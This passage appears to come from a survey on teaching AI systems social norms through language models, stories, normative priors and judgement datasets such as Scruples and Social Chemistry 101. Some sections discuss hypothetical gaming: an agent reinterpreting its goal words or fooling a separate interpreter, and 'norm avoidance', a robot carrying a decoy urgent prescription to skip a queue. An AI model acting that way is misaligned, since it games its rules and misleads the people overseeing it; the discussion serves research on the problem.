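Other normative assumptions concern what is irrelevant. In his follow-up post, *Normative assumptions*, on answers, emotions and narratives, Armstrong imagines a buyer who offers less for a product in three situations. In the first, the buyer has just heard a low random number. In the second, the seller has insulted the buyer. In the third, the seller's insults and the buyer's response will be broadcast to the world. Armstrong calls the lower offer a bias after the random number, perfectly rational in the broadcast, and something in between after the private insult. The behaviour is the same each time, but the judgement depends on a shared view that people care about their dignity and don't care about random numbers.

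### Language models as the missing link

Armstrong later argued that language models can supply these assumptions. They are trained on a vast amount of text in which people explain each other's behaviour, so a learner could give a model a description of what someone did and ask what that person wanted. The theorem would still be true, but the learner would no longer rely on behaviour alone.

Armstrong illustrated the idea with GPT-3. He described Kasparov playing Deep Blue for $700,000 and moving his queen to d3 when d4 would have been better, then asked whether Kasparov really wanted to win. The reply was that he definitely did, and it mentioned the money and the prestige. When Armstrong changed the opponent to Kasparov's young daughter, the reply was that nobody could be certain, but that Kasparov probably cared more about her enjoying the game.

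The prompts are an illustration rather than a test, which would need many cases and a way to score the answers. Armstrong picked examples that are obvious to people, and he gave away the motive in the second prompt by writing that Kasparov was trying to encourage his daughter to play. A commenter got the same results from text-davinci-003, a version trained on human feedback, but mostly unhelpful answers from the original davinci model. The original model may have learned the assumptions without applying them when asked. But the feedback seems to have mattered, and its content depends on whom the developer hired and how it instructed them.

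Later researchers have measured a related ability, theory of mind, which means working out what other people believe and want. Many of the tests use short stories, and early results were fragile, as reported in the much-cited paper "Large language models fail on trivial alterations to theory-of-mind tasks". *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) and *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025) combine language models with explicit models of how people plan. The explicit models make the assumptions easier to inspect, but modelling people as rational agents brings back the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann questioned.

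A high score on tests of this kind shows that the model shares people's assumptions about goals, because the correct answers come from the story's author or from other people's judgements. That supports Armstrong's claim, but it doesn't show that the assumptions are true.

A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested using the model to predict behaviour from goals instead of goals from behaviour. Writers seldom state what a person's actions show about their goals, and such statements are often wrong because goals are hard to put into words. Behaviour is easier to describe. A learner could therefore estimate how likely a person with a given goal would be to act in a given way, then use Bayesian inference to infer the goal from the behaviour. For norms, the model could estimate how likely the customer would be to write "he could at least have asked first" under each candidate rule. The learner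 would still need a list of candidate rules. The commenter also doubted that language could capture people's true goals.

### Writing is also behaviour

On the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), Russell counted everything people have ever written down as evidence about their behaviour and therefore their preferences. If writing is behaviour, the impossibility result applies to it too. The customer who wrote to her friend about the pharmacy may have wanted to tell the truth and succeeded, wanted to deceive her friend and failed, or typed the words out of habit. A learner that takes "quite right" as approval assumes that writers mostly mean what they say.

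Gorman and Armstrong (2022) point out that people often don't state what they really want, so stated preferences do not adequately explain behaviour. They also reject inferring preferences from choices, because even irrelevant changes in how the options are presented can alter what people choose. In the follow-up post on normative assumptions, Armstrong considers training a learner to discount lies on a database of statements labelled true or false. But the labels are themselves human statements. Someone who lies can also lie about lying, and if other people do the labelling, the learner uses one group's biases to correct another's.

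Sincerity still seems a weaker assumption than rationality. To infer goals from choices, a learner needs a model of how well people plan in every kind of decision, and psychologists have documented many systematic failures of planning. Sincerity concerns only communication, and language could hardly work without a good deal of it. People believe individual lies because most statements are true. If customers regularly said "fine" about conduct they objected to, children would learn that "fine" expresses an objection.

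Sincerity is also easier to check, at least about facts. Footage can confirm that the man walked past the line, and another customer's account can contradict the first. A learner can compare private diaries with reviews by people who want a refund. Verdicts are harder to check, because if everyone in a town claims to hate queue-jumping but privately doesn't mind it, their accounts will all agree.

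This kind of insincerity matters less for norms than for values, because an injunctive norm depends largely on what people demand of each other in public. A customer who would love to jump the queue but scolds anyone who does is helping to maintain the norm. The learner only needs to know that she really makes this demand, whatever she privately wants. She may not even have a settled wish, since *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that people partly construct their preferences. *Data for IRL*, a summary of research on what data inverse reinforcement learning needs, lists social norms among the influences that hide people's values, whereas for a learner trying to find the norms, private values are the distraction.

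### Whether the words pick out the right things

Armstrong qualified his proposal by noting that a language model works with descriptions, and that its words may not refer to the right things in the world. The model might write sensible sentences about "human flourishing" while a machine guided by it applies those words to the wrong things. This symbol grounding problem is worst in future situations that no writer has described, because nobody has defined the words for them.

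Armstrong and Mindermann had described the same problem with a poker example. Alice, who has a strong hand, calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. She makes the same move in both cases, though her goals are opposite. If Alice were a computer program, reading her code might reveal which goal she has. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. Reading the code works only if the variable labelled as her chance of winning represents that chance.

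One commenter on Armstrong's post expected grounding to be no real problem for sufficiently capable models. People write that dogs are mammals more often than they write that dogs are reptiles, because dogs are mammals, so a model that learns the patterns of text also learns about the world. This argument is convincing for facts that writers state directly, but less so for how often people do things, since web text mentions murder more than breathing. Another commenter added that the meaning of "flourishing" is partly open even in human language.

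Another concern in the discussion was that a machine given a goal in words, such as "ensure human flourishing", would find it easier to achieve if the meaning of the words could shift, even if the machine had a correct picture of the world. A pharmacy robot told to prevent pushing in might declare the space at the counter to be a separate line. One reply was that this can happen only if the system pursuing the goal also controls the system that interprets it, and that language models are not agents with goals of their own. Against this, it was argued that a separate system could still manipulate or fool the interpreter.

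Developers now routinely use language models as agents, so the claim that they are not agents is less reassuring than it once was. Keeping the interpreter separate still seems sensible, but the interpreter should have evidence other than the agent's own account, such as the camera footage. Everyday norms are also easier to ground than flourishing, because a camera can show who stood behind whom. But even a queue depends partly on what people think. Five customers scattered across a waiting room may form a queue if each remembers who arrived before them, and a machine that could recognise only visible queues would miss it.

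### Wrong models of the actor

The impossibility result should leave a careful learner uncertain, but a learner with a false assumption can be confident and wrong. Statisticians call a model misspecified when none of the possibilities it considers is the true one. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out how far people's behaviour can depart from the standard models before the inferred rewards become wrong. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concludes that even very mild misspecification can cause very large errors. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) analyses this problem and the ambiguity of rewards in a single framework.

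Steinhardt and Evans describe the practical side of this problem in an essay that Rohin Shah included in the *Value Learning* sequence. A learner can be wrong about what a person could do, knew, or was planning. Written accounts affect each of these errors differently.

If a learner wrongly believes that someone had an option, it may infer that the person strongly wanted to avoid it. For example, a learner watching footage of a pharmacy may infer that customers dislike the second counter if it doesn't know that the counter is closed. A written account can correct this in a few words, but most accounts leave out what options people had, and some invent them. An account may say that a man "could at least have asked first" when he didn't speak the language.

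The learner also has to decide what counts as an action. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a film in which someone attacks a pilot, who hits back by reflex. Labelling the reflex as an action already involves a contentious assumption about whether it reveals the pilot's values. A narrator makes a similar decision when choosing a verb. "He shoved her" and "he stumbled into her" may describe the same footage, so a written account saves the learner from having to interpret the event but also passes on the narrator's bias.

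A learner can just as easily be mistaken about what a person knew. In one of Steinhardt and Evans's examples, a person goes to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes the person knew this will infer a preference for something else, such as a walk. Someone who takes an ineffective drug may believe it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want the side effects. Accounts often state such things, as in "she didn't know it was closed", which makes this error less likely. But a bystander can only guess what somebody knew, and an angry one will tend to assume the offender knew the rule. Offenders have an incentive to claim they didn't, since ignorance is a good excuse.

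Plans are hard to infer from behaviour because they can take longer than the learner watches. Steinhardt and Evans simulated a learner observing Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it only on the last. A perfectly rational person would do it on the first day or never. One version of the learner modelled Alice as rational apart from random mistakes. After six days, it assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she finished it on the ninth, this version treated the whole sequence as random mistakes, and its estimate returned roughly to where it started. Another version allowed for Alice giving too much weight to the present, and it never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

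A learner can predict behaviour accurately and still make this kind of error. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to achieve an important goal on the hundredth. The theory that the person enjoys boring work will predict 99% of the days correctly, and may do better than a theory that has the right goal but gets a few details wrong. The wrong theory fails badly only when circumstances change, for example when a shortcut appears and the person takes it.

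Stories are good at conveying plans. "She hated every day of it, but she wanted to be a pharmacist" covers years of conduct and explains it, whereas most recorded behaviour consists of glimpses of many people. But storytellers usually know how things ended, so they may credit a successful person with a plan that never existed, or treat a sensible plan as foolish because it failed.

Even a learner that could predict a person's behaviour perfectly might not know what that person values. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a smoker who would continue smoking even if a completely effective treatment existed. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behaviour in a wide range of circumstances, but he may instead be in denial about the harm or sure that he would relapse. People use what they know about addiction to decide between these explanations. If Bob sincerely wrote that he wished he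 had never started, that would be good evidence that he doesn't value smoking.

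## Turning stories into rewards and limits for agents

An agent rewarded only for fetching medicine quickly can skip the line at a pharmacy, even if it has learned that customers should wait their turn. Some researchers have therefore turned stories into the reward an agent learns from. Others have trained a model on text to judge whether described behaviour is acceptable, then used its judgements to influence what an agent does. They call this model a normative prior because it supplies expectations about behaviour before the agent starts learning its task.

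### Quixote and the pharmacy errand

In *Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents*, Riedl and Harrison (2016) hypothesised that an AI system able to understand stories could learn the values that a culture takes for granted. Their system, Quixote, builds a reward function from stories that people write about one activity. Their university, Georgia Tech, explained the idea with the example of a robot that has to pick up a prescription as quickly as possible. The robot could rob the pharmacy, deal politely with the pharmacists or wait in line. Without further guidance, it would learn that robbery is the fastest and cheapest option.

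The storytellers know nothing about the agent's environment. They use different words for the same thing, skip steps that seem obvious and add irrelevant ones. Quixote therefore groups sentences with similar meanings, so that "he paid" and "he handed over the money" become one event, and discards sentences that fit no group. It then identifies which events come before others and which are alternatives. The result can be drawn as a graph, with an arrow, for example, from getting a prescription to buying the medicine.

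Quixote next lists the sequences of events that this order permits and merges them into a tree. Stories that begin the same way share a branch until they differ, and each path from the root to a tip is one complete way of running the errand. The system also has to match the events to actions the agent can take. *Learning From Stories* (Harrison and Riedl, 2016) automated this by turning sentences and action labels into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning. An action matches an event if their lists are similar enough, and the system removes events without a match from every story.

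Finally, the agent practises by trial and error and earns a reward whenever it advances along a branch. Its place in the tree is part of the state, so it can't collect endless rewards by walking in and out of the bank. Between two events it can do whatever is quickest, so if a storyteller writes only "he went to the pharmacy", the agent finds its own route.

In *Learning from Stories*, Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl tested the method in Pharmacy World, a simulated grid with a house, a bank, a doctor's office, a clinic and a pharmacy. The agent has to bring home a strong drug or, failing that, a weak one. The strong drug requires a prescription, and each medical examination fails a quarter of the time. The agent can steal what it needs, or it can ask and pay. For each new story event, the agent earned 10 points multiplied by the share of stories that included the event, and it lost one point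 for everything else.

After 200,000 practice runs, the agent got examined, withdrew money, bought the strong drug and went home. If the first examination failed, it tried a second, and if that failed too, it bought the weak drug. Harrison and colleagues also showed people pairs of replays and asked which agent seemed more humanlike. Some pairs compared the Quixote agent with one that had earned rewards only for getting home with a drug. In 108 such comparisons, people chose the Quixote agent 74 times and the other agent 20 times, and rated them equal 14 times.

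The test showed that a reward can keep an agent within a set of acceptable sequences when the system already has that set. The researchers wrote all 213 stories themselves and matched the events to actions by hand. Every story described an acceptable errand, so the agent never had to distinguish good examples from bad ones.

Harrison and Riedl used crowd workers' stories about a bank robbery. Their simulation had a robber, a teller, the police and 97 possible actions. An agent rewarded for getting the robber out with the money made him walk in, open the cash register, take the money and leave without dealing with anyone. Harrison and Riedl counted this as a failure because the robber interacts with the teller or the police in every story. The number of permitted sequences depended heavily on the similarity threshold used in the automatic matching. A threshold of 0.6 left 2,936 sequences,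 0.7 left 52, and 0.8 left three.

A system that can learn how people usually rob a bank is learning scripts, and a script teaches a norm only if somebody has chosen stories of good conduct. Riedl acknowledged something similar in a comment quoted in the discussion post *[Link] Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, saying that Quixote had not learned "do not steal" but simply preferred not to steal after emulating its stories. The scoring in Pharmacy World fits his description, since the agent lost no more points for a theft outside the story sequences than for a step across the floor.

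The points also depend on what storytellers mention. If only three in ten wrote that the customer paid, paying would earn 3 points, while an event that all ten mentioned would earn 10. A customer who asked to go ahead because of a sick child would earn nothing for asking unless a storyteller had mentioned it.

### Labels from a children's comic

Choosing good stories by hand takes a lot of work, so the same group looked for existing stories that already labelled behaviour as good or bad. *Goofus & Gallant*, a long-running comic strip in the American children's magazine *Highlights*, shows two boys in the same everyday situations. Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus badly, so the character's name serves as the label for each act.

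Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Norms from Stories*, took 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017, leaving out older ones because manners had changed. They replaced the boys' names with pronouns so that a program couldn't simply learn the names. They trained several classifiers on half the sentences and tested them on the rest. The best, a version of the early language model BERT, labelled 90.8% correctly. Twenty people who did the same task agreed with the comic 81.8% of the time.

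The result does not mean that the program understood manners better than people, because it had been trained on hundreds of sentences from this comic, while the people relied on general knowledge. The instructions may also have misled them. The researchers reused the procedure from their other datasets, which asked people to consider whether the behaviour would be surprising. That is closer to asking about a descriptive norm, whereas the comic teaches injunctive ones.

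A prior for agents has to work outside the comic. Frazier and colleagues tested theirs on 555 story events from *Plotto*, a 1928 handbook of plots for writers, and on 445 events from summaries of science fiction. They had removed racist and misogynistic plots from *Plotto*, and they kept only events whose labels people largely agreed on. The last column below is the estimated score for always giving the more common answer, calculated from the published precision and recall.

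| Test sentences | BERT, trained on the comic | XLNet, trained on the comic | BERT, after further training on similar events | XLNet, after further training on similar events | Always the commoner answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Goofus & Gallant* | 90.8% | 84.6% | – | – | about 51% |
| *Plotto* | 74.1% | 54.3% | 83.8% | 83.8% | about 74% |
| Science fiction | 65.0% | 73.1% | 87.4% | 83.9% | about 63% |

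BERT scored 74.1% on *Plotto*, no better than if it had given the same answer every time. Its answers did correlate somewhat with the labels, at 0.34 on a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 1, so it had learned something from the comic. Its correlation on the comic was 0.82. The classifiers improved greatly with labelled examples from the new source, but a developer who wants an agent to respect norms in an unfamiliar setting will often have none.

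A label of "good" or "bad" also doesn't explain why the classifier made a mistake. In *Machine Learning Approaches for Principle Prediction in Naturally Occurring Stories* (2022), Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues therefore had people name the principle at stake in each of 772 comics. The researchers sorted the free-form answers into 13 classes, such as politeness, patience and cleanliness. A model given descriptions of the scenes chose the right class 32% of the time, and the right class was among its top three choices 53% of the time. The model did worse when it was also given the pictures.

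People did worse still, at 14% and 37%. However, they judged only 13 comics, one for each principle, and the model received an explicit signal of whether the character had upheld or violated the principle. Merging the classes into eight raised people's accuracy to 24% and the model's to 35%. Waiting one's turn could count as patience, politeness or respect, and the people who supplied the original labels had no shared definitions of these words. If a program answered "respect", its developers would have a clue about its mistake but would not know which rule it had applied.

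### Letting the prior influence a choice

Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, attached the comic classifier to agents with tasks of their own. The most direct method is policy shaping, in which the prior adjusts the agent's preferences each time it chooses an action:

L′(a) = L(a) × (L_norm − L_non)

L(a) is the score the agent's task training gives to action a. L_norm and L_non are the classifier's scores for the action being normative and non-normative, based on a sentence describing it. The agent turns the adjusted scores L′(a) into probabilities using the exponential formula used in inverse reinforcement learning, with β = 1, and samples an action from them.

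The numbers below are invented for a robot that arrives at the pharmacy and finds people waiting:

| Action | Task score | Acceptability (L_norm − L_non) | Adjusted score | Chance before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk past the line to the counter | 3.0 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 67% | 11% |
| Join the end of the line | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 24% | 65% |
| Ask to go ahead | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 9% | 24% |

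The prior makes joining the line the most likely choice but doesn't forbid anything. If the errand became urgent enough to give walking past a task score of 10, the adjusted score would be 4.0 and the robot would probably push in. Multiplying also fails when both scores are negative. If shouting at the pharmacist has a task score of −2 and an acceptability of −1.5, the product is +3, which makes a useless and rude act as attractive as joining the line. Adding the scores would avoid this problem, but someone would have to decide how to weight them.

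Al Nahian and colleagues also tried using the prior during learning, multiplying the task reward by either L_norm or the difference between the two scores. They compared the methods in three small text worlds, where the agent chooses from a list of commands. Fifty crowd workers helped write the sentences describing the actions, so that the researchers' wording wouldn't favour the method.

| World | Conflict between task and norms | Agent without the prior | Prior multiplies the reward | Prior adjusts each choice |
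|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground: get ready for a team game | None; courtesy is optional and free | Learned to skip the optional acts | About 40% normative acts with L_norm | About 40% normative acts |
| Superhero: stop a bank robbery | The violent route is shorter | Favoured violence | Almost always peaceful | Mostly peaceful |
| Clerk: stamp forms in a post office | Each helpful act forfeits a reward | No helpful acts | Almost no helpful acts | Far more helpful acts, but about 40% of the best task score |

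Multiplying the reward was enough when the agent could also reach the goal by behaving decently. It did not help the post office customers, perhaps because a kind act that earns no task reward still earns nothing after multiplication. Only policy shaping produced much helpful behaviour there, but it left many forms unstamped.

The playground figures call for some caution. The researchers counted any available act as normative if the task did not require it and it did not end the game in failure, a definition that, taken literally, includes annoying a teammate.

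The prior's scores were worse than its record on the comic would suggest. On average it rated making fun of others (0.324 for normative against 0.202 for non-normative) and shooting the robbers (0.324 against 0.289) as more normative than not, but rated "go south" as non-normative (0.279 against 0.365). The behaviour of an agent governed by descriptions also depends on how fairly a person or program describes its options. The researchers trained one type of agent in the superhero world on three sets of descriptions. With two sets it strongly preferred the peaceful acts, but with the third it mixed peaceful and violent ones, because the classifier had misjudged some of the sentences.

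### Harm and score in adventure games

These worlds were small, and their designers had built in the conflicts. Commercial adventure games are much larger, and many reward players for theft and violence. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) annotated 25 text adventures so that researchers could measure how much harm an agent does while playing for points. They also gave agents an "artificial conscience", a model with commonsense moral knowledge that steers their actions. They reported that it made agents behave better without lowering their performance.

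In *Zork*, one of these games, an agent earns points by breaking into a house and taking what it finds. The agent types its own commands, and with around 10¹⁴ possibilities at each step, it needs a program to propose a few sensible ones. *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) builds moral judgement into that program. Its agent, GALAD, learns to propose commands from records of other games. Delphi, a model trained on crowd judgements, estimates the probability that each example command is bad, and training weights the example by one minus that probability. A command that is 90% likely to be bad therefore gets a tenth of the full weight. As a result, the agent rarely proposes the worst commands, and a model with 117 million parameters can stand in for Delphi, which has 11 billion, during play.

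| Agent | Harm score | Share of game completed |
|---|---|---|
| No moral prior | 2.35 | 3.48% |
| Artificial conscience from Jiminy Cricket | 1.48 | 3.39% |
| The same, with more data on how games are played | 2.16 | 3.62% |
| GALAD | 1.26 | 3.76% |
| GALAD trained to prefer bad commands | 2.20 | 3.49% |
| GALAD with penalties subtracted from its reward | 1.53 | 2.45% |
| GALAD with access to the true harm labels | 0.45 | 3.52% |

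Ammanabrolu and colleagues describe GALAD as 25% less harmful than its best rival. That figure is for harm divided by completion, while the harm score itself was 15% lower. In the third row, records of play made the agent more competent but also considerably more harmful, which suggests that the records contained bad habits as well as good tactics. Adding penalties to the reward hurt the agent's performance, because it then had to learn two conflicting things at once. In the last row, harm fell by nearly two-thirds when the agent could consult the correct answers, which implies that most of the remaining harm came from mistaken judgements about which acts are harmful.

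These agents all completed less than 4% of a game on average, so the results are weak evidence about conflicts that arise only for a competent player. The labels are also doubtful. They ignore context, so breaking into a house is labelled bad whatever the reason. When Ammanabrolu and colleagues showed people 210 labelled moments with the 15 turns before each, the people agreed with the label on whether the act was good or bad only 67% of the time.

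Pan and colleagues (2023) built the MACHIAVELLI benchmark from choose-your-own-adventure stories, which are easier to play. They again found some tension between collecting points and behaving well, although steering could reduce the harm. Developers now commonly use a large language model as the agent, so the scores in the table are mainly of historical interest. The choice between limiting what an agent considers and penalising what it does remains open for these newer systems too.

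### Norms over time and the case for explicit rules

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, doubted that a reward function could represent norms that depend on what has happened before. They were criticizing inverse reinforcement learning and mentioned the work on stories only in passing, but the objection applies to any learned reward. Their proof uses abstract states, but a courier robot at a pharmacy could illustrate it. The robot alternates between collecting medicine it must pay for and medicine the customer has already paid for. If the state records only where the robot is and what it is holding, the state at the counter is the same on both errands.

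However the reward function scores these states and actions, some policy that always does the same thing at the counter will collect at least as much reward as any other. That policy is wrong on half of the visits, and so is tossing a coin. The designer can add the robot's history to the state. But if the state had to include everything that any norm might depend on, the robot would never be in the same state twice and could not generalise from experience. Somebody must decide which parts of the past matter, and Arnold and colleagues argue that inverse reinforcement learning cannot do this by itself.

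Quixote partly answers the objection, because the agent's place in the tree records which events have already happened. The stories determine which events are tracked, so the method misses any that the storytellers didn't mention. Tracking events this way also enlarges the problem in proportion to the size of the tree, which had 827 nodes even for the simple pharmacy errand. GALAD's network also carries information forward from one step to the next, but it is hard to check whether it keeps what a norm requires.

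The other complaint is about accountability. People judge an act partly by the agent's intention, its reasons and what it would have done in other circumstances. A person who asks a robot why it is standing in line may want to know what it is waiting for, or how lines work, and a reward function contains no answer to either question. A reward function is also hard to correct. In Arnold and colleagues' imaginary shop, an agent can buy a trinket worth $60 to it for $30, or steal it and risk a penalty of 100. Ignoring a small penalty for time, buying gains 30 and stealing gains 60 minus 100 times the probability of being caught. Stealing gains more than buying whenever that probability is below 30%. A system that learned from such thieves would also steal, and telling it to stop would have no effect unless its designers had given it some way to use the instruction.

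Arnold and colleagues therefore want the machine to store norms as explicit statements, such as "if people are waiting, it is forbidden to go to the counter before them". Temporal logic, which has symbols for "always" and "next", can express the courier's two rules directly. The machine first finds the plans most likely to satisfy the rules, then picks the one with the highest reward. In a small grid with two goals, their agent walks to the more distant one because a rule forbids the nearer. Urgency can't make the machine break a rule, as it did when the task score rose to 10. People can also read a rule, cite it in a complaint and change it.

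Defenders of learned methods can reply that no one could write all the rules, and Arnold and colleagues accept this. They suggest learning rules from spoken instructions or from examples of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, so their hybrid also needs a learner. Even a perfect rule contains words such as "waiting", and a program has to decide whether the woman reading a poster is in the queue. A trained classifier will probably make that decision, and it may be as opaque as the comic one. Making the rules explicit doesn't prevent bad rules or misread situations, but it makes it possible to tell the two apart.

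Alcaraz's 2026 thesis combines the two approaches in a system called π-NoCCHIO, after Pinocchio, which pairs a reinforcement learning agent with advisers that argue about norms. It builds partly on an architecture called Jiminy, which is unrelated to the game benchmark. The advisers represent parties such as the user, the police and the manufacturer. Each can give reasons why a norm does or does not apply in the current situation, and a reason that defeats a norm may itself be defeated, which puts the norm back in force. Alcaraz tested the system on simulated taxis with rules against speeding and stopping on the road.

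The customer's message about the pharmacy contains arguments of this kind. The sick child is a reason to let the man go ahead, and his failure to ask is a reason against it. But π-NoCCHIO cannot yet process such a message. Writing out every argument by hand would take too long, so Alcaraz developed an algorithm to extract them, but it works on tables of cases with labelled attributes, not prose.

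Exceptions also let an agent do something a flat prohibition would not, which is to arrange matters so that the norm no longer applies and then do what the norm was meant to prevent. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. If the pharmacy let robots with urgent prescriptions go first, a robot could learn to keep an urgent prescription in its basket. It would break no rule, and its advisers could explain why it was entitled to skip the line. Alcaraz proposes ways to discourage norm avoidance during training, but recognising it requires some idea of what the exception was for.

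## Training models on descriptions that people have judged

Most people would say that a robot with a decoy prescription in its basket is cheating, although they have never thought about such a robot. One way to give a machine some of this judgement is to collect many short descriptions of conduct, have people judge each one or write down the rule it illustrates, and train a model to predict their answers. The *Goofus & Gallant* classifiers were trained in a similar way on a small dataset, with labels that came from the comic. The largest dataset of this kind has more than a thousand times as many examples.

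Training usually adjusts the model to make this sum as large as possible:

Σ log p(jₙ | sₙ)

Here sₙ is the nth description, jₙ is a person's judgement of it, and p is the probability the model assigns to that judgement. The sum is largest when the model assigns high probability to the judgements people gave. A well-trained model therefore estimates how a member of this group of judges would answer this question, so what it learns depends on who the judges were and what the researchers asked.

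### Verdicts from a forum and rules from crowd workers

On the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and other members vote in the comments. *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) turned 32,766 of these posts into a dataset. Each anecdote comes with a tally of votes for five verdicts: the poster is wrong, the other person is wrong, everybody is, nobody is, or the voter needs more information. One poster told a door-to-door salesman "Sorry, not interested" and shut the door before he could speak. A friend thought this was rude, but all seven voters sided with the poster.

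In a sample of the data, 54.4% of the votes blamed the other person and 29.8% blamed the author. Perhaps most people who post are innocent but have been criticised, or perhaps they tell the story in their own favour. The votes can't show which explanation is right, since the voters read only the author's side.

Norms also differ in importance, so Lourie and colleagues built a second dataset, made up of 10,000 pairs of briefly described actions taken from the posts. Crowd workers chose the less ethical action in each pair. In one pair, all five workers judged telling a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in the library to be less ethical than putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. Their choice ranks the two actions but doesn't show whether either one breaks a norm.

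For *Social Chemistry 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) collected rules instead of verdicts. Crowd workers read a one-sentence situation and wrote one to five rules of thumb that it brought to mind, as if explaining acceptable conduct to a five-year-old. Each rule had to contain a judgement and an action, make sense by itself, and apply to more than one case. For example, if someone didn't tip a cashier last Tuesday, an acceptable rule was "It's usually OK not to tip cashiers in retail or grocery stores", while "It's rude to be cheap" was too vague and a rule that mentioned last Tuesday was too specific.

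| Dataset | Descriptions | Answers | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scruples, anecdotes | 32,766 forum posts | 626,714 votes on who was in the wrong | Forum members, with a median of eight votes per post |
| Scruples, pairs | 10,000 pairs of actions from those posts | Which action is less ethical | At least five crowd workers per pair |
| Social Chemistry 101 | 104,000 sentences from two Reddit forums, an advice column and a collection of short stories | 292,000 rules of thumb | 137 crowd workers, 94% of whom had spent ten or more years in the United States |

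The ETHICS dataset (2020), by Hendrycks and colleagues, covers several categories of ethical question. Forbes and colleagues describe it as an attempt to give scenarios a numerical utility. The Moral Stories dataset (2021), by Emelin and colleagues, consists of short narratives that pair an action that follows a stated norm with one that departs from it.

Workers on Social Chemistry 101 also labelled who should heed a rule, how good or bad the action in it is, whether the action is legal, how much cultural pressure they felt about it, and what share of people would probably agree. Forbes and colleagues associate cultural pressure with descriptive norms, but the workers reported what their culture encourages or frowns upon, which is closer to an injunctive norm. None of the labels records how often people take the action.

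The agreement label is a guess that depends partly on who makes it. When Forbes and colleagues had 50 workers label each of 400 rules, women, city dwellers and people in Democratic-leaning states tended to estimate higher agreement, though the effects were small. The workers were also far from representative of humanity, since 89% were white and the study deliberately covered only English-speaking cultures in North America.

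### One queue-jumper in two datasets

The same description can appear in both datasets, because Forbes and colleagues took about 30,000 situations from the titles Lourie and colleagues collected, but did not use the votes. Suppose the man from the pharmacy had posted his story to the forum under the title "Am I the asshole for going straight to the counter because my son was ill?"

In Scruples, the post would become a title, a text and a vote count. Six members might vote that he was wrong and four that nobody was. Each voter would have read the whole story, including whether he asked first, and weighed the son's illness against the other customers' wait. A model trained on the vote count could learn that about 60% of such voters would blame him. But the count doesn't show which facts mattered to them, so the model would have to infer that from thousands of other posts.

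In Social Chemistry 101, a worker would see only the title, shortened to something like "going straight to the counter because my son was ill". The worker might write three rules:

- It's rude to cut in line.
- It's understandable to put your child's health first.
- It's kind to let someone with an emergency go ahead.

The first two rules concern the man, and the third concerns the customers he walked past. Voters judged those customers' conduct only by blaming or excusing them along with him. A model trained on the rules could therefore generate several norms relevant to the incident and identify whom each one applies to. It would not learn which rule takes priority when they conflict, because the workers never had to decide.

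Each method also misses information when people have only a few minutes per case. *Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media* (2022) reports that many situations in Social Chemistry 101 have few rules, and that in most of these the rules support only one side. The researchers had to create rules for the other side by replacing words of judgement with their opposites. The dataset's instructions may have contributed to this imbalance, since they told workers not to write both a rule and its inversion. That ruled out pairs such as "it's rude to cut in line" and "it's okay to cut in line", which are not repetitive if different people believe them.

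Forbes and colleagues trained several language models of the time on the rules and had people rate the rules the models wrote for new situations. On a relevance scale from 1 to 3, the best model's rules averaged about 2.8, against about 1.2 for rules picked at random. The models were much worse at matching a requested level of agreement with a rule or cultural pressure behind it, with F1 scores around 0.4 out of 1.

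### How disagreement limits accuracy

Anyone who trains a model on verdicts needs to know the best score it could achieve. Forum members disagree, so even a perfect model of the community would sometimes predict the wrong verdict. Lourie and colleagues estimated the best achievable score by imagining an oracle that knows what share of the community would give each verdict but not which members happened to vote. They estimated these shares from the votes and the pattern of agreement across the whole dataset, then calculated the oracle's average score.

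The scores below are F1 scores averaged over the possible answers, with a maximum of 1:

| Task | Best trained model | People | Estimated best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was in the wrong | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Which of two actions is worse | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

The models are versions of BERT and RoBERTa and are several generations old, but the gap between the two tasks is still informative. The best model came close to human performance on short actions, which suggests that it had learned many simple norms. It did badly on full anecdotes, and Lourie and colleagues attribute much of this to the difficulty of following a complicated story. People scored well below the best possible on anecdotes, partly because one person's opinion does not reliably predict how a divided community will vote.

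Suppose 60% of all possible annotators would call the conduct of the man at the counter wrong and 40% would call it acceptable. A model's best answer is "wrong", but a randomly chosen annotator will agree with it only 60% of the time. Two randomly chosen annotators will agree with each other 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

Researchers usually ask several annotators and keep the majority's answer. If 40% of people would judge a behaviour acceptable, a majority of five annotators will label it "acceptable" about 32% of the time.

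| Annotators per description | Chance that the label is "acceptable" | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 5 | 32% | 68% |
| 25 | 15% | 85% |
| 101 | 2% | 98% |

Adding annotators makes the label more stable and raises the best possible accuracy towards 100%, but the community remains as divided as before. A model could score 98% on a test made entirely of contested cases while four in ten people disagreed with each answer.

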